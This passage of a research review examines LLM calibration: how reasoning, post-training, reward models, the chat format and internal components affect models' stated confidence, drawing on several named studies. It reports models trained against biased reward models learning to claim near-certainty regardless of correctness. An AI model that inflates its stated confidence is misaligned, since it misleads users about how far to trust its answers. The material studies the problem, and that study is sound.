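If a model's confidence comes from the alternatives it writes down, another model should be able to recover that confidence from the text. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers under consideration and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of that prediction to measure GPT-4o mini's uncertainty. With reasoning chains of about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o mini's AUROC was 0.84 and DeepSeek's own was 0.85. They conclude that almost all of the confidence signal is in the text, and that the model has no hidden source of confidence.

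The matching scores are weaker evidence for the first conclusion than they seem, because two signals can be equally good at finding errors and still disagree about many individual questions. The rank correlation between the reader's uncertainty and DeepSeek's confidence was only 0.57.

The design may also have helped the reader. The prompt for listing candidate answers told GPT-4o mini to include the correct answer even if it did not appear in the reasoning. This could add a new option only on questions that DeepSeek got wrong. If GPT-4o mini gave that option some probability, the reader's entropy would rise on those questions.

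The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. A model may write "maybe it's London?" because its internal state already favors two answers, so the text expresses uncertainty that existed before it. Semantic entropy measurements showed plenty of uncertainty in answers given without reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would know the answer. Podolak and Verma's narrower but still useful finding is that this model could not express much of its uncertainty as a number until it had reasoned.

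Their prompt may have widened the difference, because it told the model to keep reevaluating its confidence while reasoning and to consider what information it lacked. With a reasoning budget of zero, the model could not follow that instruction.

### Problems with more than one solution

These tests all score a single answer, but a model can also be overconfident that it has found every answer. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MuSoBench, to test this. In one part, the model must list all the timetables that satisfy a set of constraints on courses, rooms and teachers. In the other, it gets a set of numbers and must find every subset that adds up to a target. A program found all the solutions by exhaustive search, so the complete list is known for each problem.

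In one of the study's examples, the numbers are 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48, and the target is 62. There are five solutions, including 14 + 48 and 22 + 40. If a model lists only those two, both are correct, but it has found 40% of the solutions. The study scores confidence against recall, the share of solutions found, so a model that states 95% confidence in this list is overconfident by 55 percentage points.

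The study compared short reasoning in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini with long reasoning in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. With short reasoning, the models typically found few solutions but stated high confidence, and ECE on the timetables was above 0.78 in every family. With long reasoning, they found more solutions and ECE fell in all three families, to below 0.10 for o4-mini. In a small test on creative writing, Qwen3-8B was also somewhat less overconfident in thinking mode and gave more varied answers.

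Reasoning made the open models less overconfident, but they remained very overconfident. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B found 10% of the timetables and had an ECE of 0.77, which implies an average confidence of up to 87%. On the number problems it found 21%, with confidence of up to 90%.

Some of this gap may come from the wording of the prompt, which asked the models to rate their "confidence in the proposed answer" without mentioning completeness. A model could have rated only the solutions it listed, ignoring any it missed. Rating the completeness of the list as well is the more natural reading, since the task required every solution, but the study's results can't show which reading a model used. The output limit may also have lowered recall. The models could write at most 20,480 tokens, including reasoning, and some problems may have had too many solutions to fit, since each timetable takes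 up a small table. This would not explain the high confidence.

The models that reasoned at length also lowered their confidence on harder timetables, while the others stayed confident as their recall dropped. Within the long chains of reasoning, more rounds of reflection were associated with higher recall and lower confidence. With short reasoning, adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer produced more correct solutions on both tasks but improved calibration only on the timetables. Raising the randomness of the output had almost no effect.

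Combining separate runs made the answers much more complete. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B 32 times in thinking mode, pooled all the different solutions and gave each a confidence based on how often it appeared. Recall on the timetables rose from 10% to 50%, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.77 to 0.64. On the number problems, a larger share of the pooled solutions were wrong, with precision dropping from 86% to 73%.

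### The cognitive-rigidity hypothesis

Guan and colleagues propose that a model becomes overconfident when it settles too early on a narrow set of paths, which they call cognitive rigidity. For behavioral evidence, they told each model to recheck its list and correct or add to it. The table shows the timetable results, with short reasoning first and long reasoning second.

| Models | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions dropped | New solutions found, as a share of all solutions |
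|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking → thinking | 43% → 53% | 65% → 82% | 0.2% → 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 7% → 48% | 99% → 98% | 0.01% → 0.9% |
| GPT-4o mini → o4-mini | 34% → 10% | 71% → 92% | 0.3% → 1.3% |

The paper's table doesn't support its claim that models with short reasoning rarely corrected their errors even when told to reconsider. DeepSeek-V3 dropped 99% of its wrong solutions but also 93% of its correct ones, so it wasn't rigid, but it wasn't usefully correcting itself either. The last column supports the hypothesis better. Models with long reasoning found more new solutions in all three families, including on the number problems, though never more than about 3% of the total.

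Guan and colleagues also examined how Qwen3-8B weights earlier tokens. At each layer, the model gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the next step. The entropy of these weights is low when the model draws on a few tokens and high when it draws on many. With long reasoning, entropy was higher in the middle layers (roughly 15 to 30), which they interpret as keeping more paths open, and lower in the last layers, which they interpret as a firmer decision after a wider search. One summary sentence in the paper reverses the middle-layer result, but the rest of the analysis is consistent.

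The researchers rightly call this support preliminary. It comes from one small model, and they didn't change the attention to see whether confidence changed with it. Chain length may also affect the result. The entropy of weights spread over *n* tokens is at most log₂ *n*, which is about 9 for 500 tokens and 12 for 5,000, so a longer chain allows higher entropy whether or not the model is exploring. Length alone would not obviously produce the reversal in the last layers, though, so it may not be the full explanation.

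## Why the amount of overconfidence varies between models

In the multiple-choice study, reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B's calibration much worse and GPT-4o's slightly better. Models can differ this much partly because companies train them differently. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually first through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then through training that rewards the answers people prefer.

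### Training that rewards confident answers

Base models are often well calibrated, and post-training tends to make their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report as early evidence of this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the small model Mistral 7B. The base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

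The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training reward accurate probabilities and the third does not. In pretraining and fine-tuning, the penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If an answer is the right continuation in a share *q* of cases and the model gives it probability *p*, the expected penalty is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

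This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Maximizing a reward instead favors the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and answer B in the other 40%. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while a model that always gives A earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit this shift by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point.

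That argument concerns answer probability and sampled agreement. The confidence a model states depends on whether its training reward favors high figures. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using reward models, which learn people's preferences and then score another model's responses during its training. They appended a random confidence figure to each response, either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3 on a ten-point scale. The reward models consistently scored the same response higher when it carried the higher figure, even when the response was bad.

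The paper says that ordinary reinforcement learning with such a reward model made calibration worse, but its results for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite. Expected calibration error fell on four of six sets of questions with direct answers, and on five with chain of thought. For Mistral 7B with direct answers, the error rose on five sets, but by less than 0.02.

A variant of the training, in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model for its confidence, gives better evidence. Ordinary training did not ask for it, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to take effect. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results with direct answers. As before, accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average confidence.

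| Training | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, accuracy plus ECE | TruthfulQA, ECE | TruthfulQA, accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.21 | 93% | 0.46 | 87% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 94% | 0.43 | 89% |
| Same reward model, with confidence prompts | 0.22 | 100% | 0.55 | 99% |
| Corrected reward model | 0.12 | 89% | 0.40 | 87% |
| Corrected reward calculation | 0.05 | 82% | 0.35 | 79% |

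With the confidence prompts, the model seems to have learned to claim almost complete certainty. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC fell to 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The last two rows show Leng and colleagues' remedies. For the first, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence after good responses and low confidence after bad ones. For the other, they kept the reward model but removed the confidence figure before scoring the response. They then adjusted the score:

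$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score of the response alone, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.4 if it states 30%. A response that scores one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence.

Both remedies lowered confidence without reducing accuracy much, and neither needed an answer key. But they did little to help the model identify its errors. AUROC on CommonsenseQA was between 0.56 and 0.58 with either remedy and with ordinary training. The reward model can't be the only cause of overconfidence, because Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.86 on the GSM8K mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning, when it answered without reasoning and got only 12% right.

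Training that rewards calibration can leave a model less overconfident than training that rewards only correct answers, so two companies could start from the same base model and end up with very different levels of confidence. A penalty based on the Brier score is lowest on average when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right, while a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to lower its confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen2.5 3B was overconfident after training with the correctness reward and well calibrated after training with either of two rewards based on the Brier score. The pattern was similar in two other small models, except for Qwen3 4B on one set of mathematics problems, where many answers were in an invalid format.

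### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

People use post-trained models through a chat format, in which markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether post-training or the format causes the poor calibration. They gave six open models questions from the exam benchmark MMLU under three conditions: the base model with a plain-text prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model in its chat format. The difference between the first two conditions shows the effect of post-training, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the format.

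The next table gives the ECE of the answer probabilities. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on who appears to have given the answer.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format | Extra confidence in own answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 41.6 |
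| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 19.8 |

On average, post-training added 0.13 to expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format added another 0.03. The effect of post-training ranged from 0.02 in the larger Llama model to 0.32 in the smaller Gemma model. According to the paper, these scores cover all four options of each question. But Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.42 is higher than that definition allows given the model's accuracy, so the scores probably cover only the chosen answer.

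In the other experiment, the researchers put an answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. They did this for all four options of each question and measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 points with the probability of "true", 18 with the percentage and 27 with the phrases.

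The abstract's "up to 26% higher confidence" is the average over six models for the phrases. Individual models ranged from 2.5 to 46 points (last column of the table). GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers labelled as its own, by 8 to 22 points depending on the method. This effect may help explain the large overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found on HaluEval, where they told models that a supplied answer was their own.

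Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. The average overconfidence per option was therefore 25 to 54 points in the assistant's turn and 9 to 36 points in the user's.

Most of these answers were ones the model would not have chosen, because the researchers planted each option. The question also changed slightly, from whether "your answer" was correct to whether "the answer" was, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of whose turn the answer appeared in. It does make sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, an unlikely explanation, because sycophancy should raise confidence in the user's answers. The effect still averaged 8 to 20 points in open-ended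 tests with a single answer per question.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This requires no training, and it reduced average ECE from 0.50 to 0.24 when confidence was expressed in phrases, from 0.61 to 0.43 when it was expressed as a percentage, and from 0.29 to 0.19 when it was measured by the probability of "true". The reduced ECE was lower than the base models' average only for phrases.

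Three quarters of the options were wrong, though, so lowering confidence in every option would reduce ECE. A model that gave every option 25% would have a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.19. After relabelling, the average Brier scores were 0.18 with phrases, 0.21 with the probability of "true" and 0.35 with percentages, so on average the models did little or no better than a constant 25%. But the two Qwen3 models' Brier scores fell to about 0.06 with phrases, which required giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Relabelling may therefore make confidence more informative in some models but only lower it in others.

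### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, for the internal parts that produce high confidence. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position. The models answered a factual question and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99.

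The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured the effect on confidence just before the model wrote its figure, using the raw scores *z* that it gave to high numbers (*H*, from 70 to 99) and low numbers (*K*, from 0 to 30):

$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{c \in K} z_c$$

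A higher *D* means that the model leans toward high confidence. Zhao and colleagues kept the cases in which replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one sharply lowered *D*, which means the model had been more confident in the wrong answer. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Their estimate multiplies the change in one component's output by the sensitivity of *D* to the next component's input, averaged over several points between the two versions of the conversation.

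Removing 3,000 connections from each network, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated between 74% and 79% of *D*. The most important components were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions, but they differed between the models. Qwen relied almost entirely on MLP blocks, while the most important component in Llama was an attention head. Some early layers of Llama ranked highly in the estimate, but disabling them one at a time had no effect.

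A control experiment on Qwen tested what these components respond to by replacing the model's wrong answers. For example, when asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". Substituting the right answer, in this case "politician", lowered *D* by 8.5 on average. Other replacements lowered it by similar amounts: 8.2 for a synonym, 7.7 for another plausible but wrong answer such as "priest", and 8.7 for something unrelated such as "board game". The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, whether or not it was right.

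The own-answer effect also has a limit, at least in these selected cases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence in answers placed in the assistant's turn. All of these replacements were placed there, but the model was still less confident in them than in the answer it had actually produced.

To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference *v* between a component's output with the model's own wrong answer and its output with the replacement. They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was stating its confidence:

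$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the component's normal output and α sets the strength of the change. Applying the change to the ten most important components reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. In a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ECE fell from 0.65 to 0.07.

The gains were smaller on MMLU, and they came mainly from lower confidence. Qwen answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and stated 91% confidence on average. At the best strength, its ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.19 and its Brier score from 0.31 to 0.26. A model that gave every answer 62.5% confidence would have had a better Brier score, 0.23. On PopQA, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 improved Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the stronger change probably removed useful differences in confidence.

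Zhao and colleagues say they have found a core group of components that pushes confidence up, not the whole system that produces it. In cases where putting in the right answer raised confidence, they found a separate group, and the ten most important components in each group did not overlap. Because the study included no base models, it can't show whether post-training created or strengthened these components. They suggest comparing versions of a model from different stages of training.

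### Phrases in the reasoning text

The wording of a chain of thought also predicts confidence, in ways that vary between models. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each chain and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. They then used regression to estimate how this probability varied with the frequency of phrases of one to five words.

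Some of the results are intuitive. In the version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, "really stuck" was the two-word phrase most strongly linked to low confidence. In the Llama version, the single word most strongly linked to low confidence was "listed", probably from remarks that the answer was not listed among the options. In both models, "perhaps" was also linked to lower confidence, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing such hedges raised stated confidence.

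More surprisingly, "wait" and longer phrases about double-checking an answer were associated with higher confidence in the Llama version. Models may tend to write these after settling on an answer. Many phrases appeared in several models, but the same phrase could accompany high confidence in one and low confidence in another. Ozaki and colleagues could not identify any with a consistent effect.

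To test whether the phrases affect confidence, the researchers told each model to reason again without the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models. In Phi-4 mini it fell from 0.29 to 0.13, while accuracy stayed at about 65%. The paper says this method works without reducing performance, but accuracy fell from 62% to 25% in the Llama version of R1. In Llama 3.3, accuracy fell by ten percentage points and calibration got worse.

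The opposite instruction casts more doubt on a causal effect. If the phrases raised ECE, telling the models to use them should have increased it, but ECE fell in five of the nine models. In Phi-4 mini, it again fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Both instructions lowered ECE in these five models, so something else about the new prompt probably caused the change.

### Six models on one task

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compared newer commercial models. The models read three students' handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets, so relying on age stereotypes would lead to wrong matches. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

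The first three columns of figures show results when the models were not told where the answers came from. The correlations combine four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Correct | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 1 | −0.02 |
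| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 38 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 60 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 65 | 0.02 |

Overconfidence ranged over 92 points across the models, mostly because their accuracy varied widely. Accuracy ranged over 71 points, and confidence over only 24. Two models that state similar confidence on a task can therefore differ greatly in overconfidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated just under 90% confidence, but Gemini was right three times as often.

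Lee concludes that stated confidence is a trait of the model and that, in five of the six models, it gives no useful information about individual answers. That conclusion is too broad for a test with three short texts on one topic. The study ran more than a thousand sessions, but they repeated the same three judgments. If a model is always most confident in its answer about the hockey text and usually gets it wrong, that one text can produce a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy. The same model's confidence might still distinguish right answers from wrong ones on more varied questions. Lee describes the work as a case study and warns against treating its accuracy figures as typical rates.

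Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. When the prompt said that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. If its confidence stayed near 68%, its average across all versions of the prompt, most of the underconfidence disappeared. In another version, the models divided 100% probability among the three possible writers. Claude's top choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the right writer only 59% on average. DeepSeek gave the right writer 25%, less than the one-third it would have given by treating all three as equally likely.

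OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was far less overconfident than the company's older GPT-4o because it was both more accurate and less confident. It also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a similar improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, measured by the probability each model gave its answers. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on medical exam questions where that probability averaged 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. DeepSeek V4's result shows that newer models are not always better calibrated.

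A model that is well calibrated on one task may be overconfident on another. GPT-5.6 Sol was only one point overconfident in Lee's study, but it greatly overrated some of its coding work in *AgentTime*. Developers' reports may not help users predict such differences, because the ones Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed had no calibration results.

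## Why studies of reasoning and confidence disagree

Studies of how reasoning affects confidence differ in the confidence figures, comparisons and questions they use. The table sorts the main studies by the source of the confidence figure. The last column gives the effect of adding reasoning or, in studies that vary reasoning budget or effort, of increasing it.

| Study | Source of confidence | Contrast | Models | Questions | Measure | Result |
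|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Answer probability | Prompt | Seven chat models | MMLU | Mean probability, ECE | Higher confidence, especially in wrong answers; ECE worse in five models |
| Welch and colleagues | Answer probability | Prompt; version trained to reason | Image-and-text models | Questions about images | Rejection ratio | Worse ranking |
| Welch and colleagues | Sampled agreement | Prompt | Image-and-text models | Questions about images | Rejection ratio | Better ranking on three of four sets |
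| Althoubi | Sampled agreement | Reasoning mode off or on | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Mathematics, multiple choice | Matching errors, AUROC | Errors match more often; slightly worse ranking |
| Xiong and colleagues | Stated | Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Five sets | ECE, AUROC | ECE better on four sets; AUROC mixed |
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated, in ten bands | Model pair | Six reasoning models and their chat counterparts | Trivia, exams | ECE, Brier, AUROC | Better in most comparisons |
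| Podolak and Verma | Stated | Budget, from zero | R1-Distill-Qwen | 270 open questions | AUROC | Better |
| Guan and colleagues | Stated, for a whole list | Model pair or mode | Three families | Timetables, number puzzles | ECE against share of solutions found | Better |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Stated | Length requested in prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 trap questions | Confidence minus accuracy | Less overconfident |
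| Mei and colleagues | Stated | Effort level | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Five sets | ECE | Better on average; worse on SimpleQA and on questions always answered wrongly |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% ranges | Effort level | Nine reasoning models | 400 statistics | Share of ranges containing the true value | No significant change |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Predicted expert label | Token budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Climate statements, cancer hazards | Average rating against experts' | Evidence overrated more at small budgets |

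Any two of these studies differ in how they obtain the model's confidence, what they compare, or which questions they use, so a disagreement between them has several possible explanations.

### Two headlines from the same data

Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly and gets 50 right. Its confidence averages 90% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, so its mean confidence is 85%, which is 35 points above its accuracy. With reasoning, it gets 70 right, and its confidence averages 95% on right answers and 90% on wrong ones. Its mean confidence is now (70 × 95 + 30 × 90) / 100, or 93.5%, which is 23.5 points above its accuracy.

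One paper could report that reasoning cut overconfidence by a third, and another that reasoning made the model more confident when it was wrong. Both would be correct. If *a* is accuracy, *r* is average confidence in right answers and *w* is average confidence in wrong ones, the overall gap is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,w - a\,(1-r)$$

Wrong answers add (1 − *a*)*w* to the gap, and right answers subtract *a*(1 − *r*) because the model's confidence in them is below 100%. In the example, wrong answers add 40 points without reasoning. With reasoning, they add only 27, because the model gives far fewer of them, although it is more confident in each one.

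Whether the gap between confidence and accuracy grows or shrinks therefore depends on how much accuracy improves. With the higher confidence figures, the gap would be 42.5 points if the model still got half the questions right. It would fall below the original 35 points only if accuracy rose above about 58%.

Counts of confident errors can suggest that reasoning makes overconfidence worse or better, depending on the confidence cutoff. If every answer had exactly the average confidence for its group, the number of wrong answers with at least 85% confidence would rise from 0 to 30 with reasoning, while the number with at least 75% would fall from 50 to 30.

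In the study by Fu and colleagues, reasoning raised the probability GPT-4o gave to its wrong answers but slightly lowered its expected calibration error (ECE), so the same model could be reported as more overconfident or as better calibrated. Reasoning worsened ECE in five of the seven models but worsened the Brier score in only four. The difference is due to Gemma 2 9B, whose ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.24 while its Brier score fell from 0.53 to 0.50.

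Mei and colleagues also report maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band. With deeper reasoning, it fell across all the questions but rose on those the models always got wrong. They point out that the worst band usually holds only a few answers, so this measure is a poor guide to typical overconfidence.

### Gains in accuracy

Differences in accuracy explain much of the disagreement within single studies. They account for most of GPT-3.5's improvement in 2023, and they explain why more reasoning effort helped calibration on GPQA but not on SimpleQA.

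Changes in accuracy don't explain the conflict between the two best-known results. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all seven models that Fu and colleagues tested, even where reasoning left the answer unchanged. The increases ranged from 0.02 (both GPT models and Gemma) to 0.15 (the two Llama models). On the trivia questions used by Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models had lower ECE than their chat counterparts, though they were often no more accurate.

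### Answer probability against stated confidence

The most obvious remaining difference between these two studies is how they measure confidence. After reasoning, the probability a model assigns to its answer mostly reflects the conclusion it reached, while the confidence it states can still reflect doubts it expressed along the way. If this explanation is right, reasoning should make answer probability a worse guide to errors and stated confidence a better one.

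Results from separate studies fit that pattern. Cacioli found that, without reasoning, the uncertainty of Gemma 3 4B's first answer token identified its errors better than its stated confidence did. With reasoning, Welch and colleagues found that answer probability lost most of its value, while Podolak and Verma found that stated confidence became much more useful. The studies used different models and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

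Research on model internals offers some indirect support. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that a model encodes calibration and stated confidence along directions at right angles to each other, so a change along one leaves the other unaffected. This suggests that a model's stated confidence can vary independently of other information it holds about its answer, although the finding doesn't concern answer probability.

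The explanation has exceptions. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, reasoning with its alternatives removed also seems to have raised stated confidence. Answer probability can also still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones after reasoning. In the example about the toddler and the grocery money, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of 94%, while answers after correct reasoning got more than 99%, according to Fu and colleagues. The difference is small and comes from one example.

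A direct test would record both figures from the same model on the same questions, with and without reasoning. Michael and colleagues came fairly close, but they prompted for brief reasoning before both figures.

### Ordinary models against reasoning models

Fu and colleagues tested chat models, while Yoon and colleagues found their gains in reasoning models. The type of model matters even when the source of confidence is the same. On NonambigQA, the expected calibration error of R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence fell from 0.359 with no reasoning to 0.195 with its full chain of reasoning. Chat models answering the same questions had their best Brier scores before writing any reasoning.

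The style of reasoning may matter more than the training, since chat models also improved after seeing examples of slow thinking. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) objects that such findings are observational. This objection is fair for comparisons between separately trained models, but less so for the experiments in which Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning.

The paper's experiment suggests that checking may be partly a result of learning to state confidence, as well as a cause of better-calibrated confidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on confidence labels based on agreement among the models' sampled answers. The models became better calibrated and also began to check their own reasoning, although nobody had trained them to do so.

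The type of model doesn't explain why answer probability performed poorly. Welch and colleagues found answer probability even less useful in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to work step by step.

### Some reasoning against more reasoning

Fu and colleagues compared letter-only answers with short arguments, while Yoon and colleagues compared fairly direct reasoning with long chains. Both results could hold for the same model if a short argument for one answer raises confidence and a longer chain that considers alternatives lowers it again. The results from R1-Distill-Qwen's edited chains are consistent with this explanation.

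The studies are hard to compare by amount of reasoning because their labels don't match. "Heavy" reasoning in Hiremath and Hiremath's study meant about 2,048 tokens, while Hobor and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Reasoner 2,000 tokens at "low" effort. With reasoning off, Althoubi's smaller model wrote about 1,100 tokens per question on MMLU-Pro, five times as many as Podolak and Verma's model wrote with a 200-token reasoning budget.

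The results of Podolak and Verma and of Yoon and colleagues suggest that, for stated confidence, going from no reasoning to some matters more than adding more. Results for newer models are similar. Hobor and colleagues also scored each model's estimates and ranges together, penalizing both wrong estimates and badly sized ranges. Reasoning effort significantly changed this score in four of the nine models. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort and then leveled off. The two Gemini models and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored better at low effort, which the researchers attribute to skipped questions. They also cite OpenEstimate, a benchmark by Marzoev and colleagues, where changing the effort level had little effect on six leading models.

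### Difficult questions

The effect of reasoning on calibration seems to depend more on whether a model can work out the answer or has to recall it than on how hard the question is. GPQA and SimpleQA are both hard, but more reasoning effort improved calibration on GPQA and worsened it on SimpleQA.

Even that distinction doesn't cover every result, because reasoning models had better calibrated confidence on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which also test recall. One possible reason is that thinking about a half-remembered fact can reveal that the memory is weak, even if it doesn't improve the answer. Question selection may also contribute to the difference, since SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once.

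### Small samples

Chance can't explain the conflict between the two largest studies. The MMLU study used more than 15,000 questions, so the margin of error on a model's accuracy is less than one percentage point. Yoon and colleagues used 1,000 questions per set, which gives a margin of about three points. Some of the differences they found are smaller than that, such as EXAONE's ECE of 0.302 against 0.288 on NonambigQA, but R1-Distill-Qwen improved by about 10 points on the same questions.

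The budget studies provide weaker evidence. Hiremath and Hiremath call their results illustrative, and one of their ECE values is 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.049 across runs. Lacombe and colleagues used 300 climate statements, and how they presented them made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated the evidence by 0.07 on the four-level scale when it judged statements one at a time, and by 0.35 when it received them all at once.

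The studies also tested few models, a problem that adding questions would not solve. Lacombe and colleagues varied the reasoning budget in one model, and Mei and colleagues in two. Three of the six reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested were built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and Podolak and Verma used one of those three.

### Repeating a study and testing its idea another way

A direct replication uses the same prompts, questions and measure as the original study, on the same models or new ones. If it fails on new models, the likely explanations are chance or differences between the models. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different design, and if it fails, any of the design differences could be the reason.

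A search by topic found no direct replication, successful or failed, of the studies by Fu, Mei, Lacombe or Yoon and their colleagues, though one may exist among the papers that cite them. As far as is known, the dispute rests on studies with different designs. The code for the Fu and Yoon studies is public, so other researchers could repeat both on newer open models.

A result from one model does not always hold for others. The closest thing to a direct replication involves prompts that Xiong and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 in 2023. One of these, Top-K prompting, lowered GPT-3.5's calibration error. It later did the same for three of the four reasoning models that Mei and colleagues studied, but not for the fourth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or for the four chat models that Yoon and colleagues tested.

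Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest conceptual test of the claim about effort in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They split 105 items from COPA, an existing test of commonsense reasoning, into 210 pairs of statements, such as "The tire on my bike was flat" and "I pumped air into the tire". People and eight reasoning models rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second statement was, given the first. Each model rated each pair 30 times.

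The researchers then compared low and high effort on 30 of the pairs. The median rating did not change significantly for any pair in any model, which they contrast with Mei and colleagues' finding that more reasoning increases overconfidence. The two results don't really conflict, because the ratings don't measure the model's confidence. A rating of 50 for the tire pair is a judgment about what cyclists do, and a model can be quite sure that 50 is right. The pairs also have no answer key, so the ratings can't be compared with accuracy.

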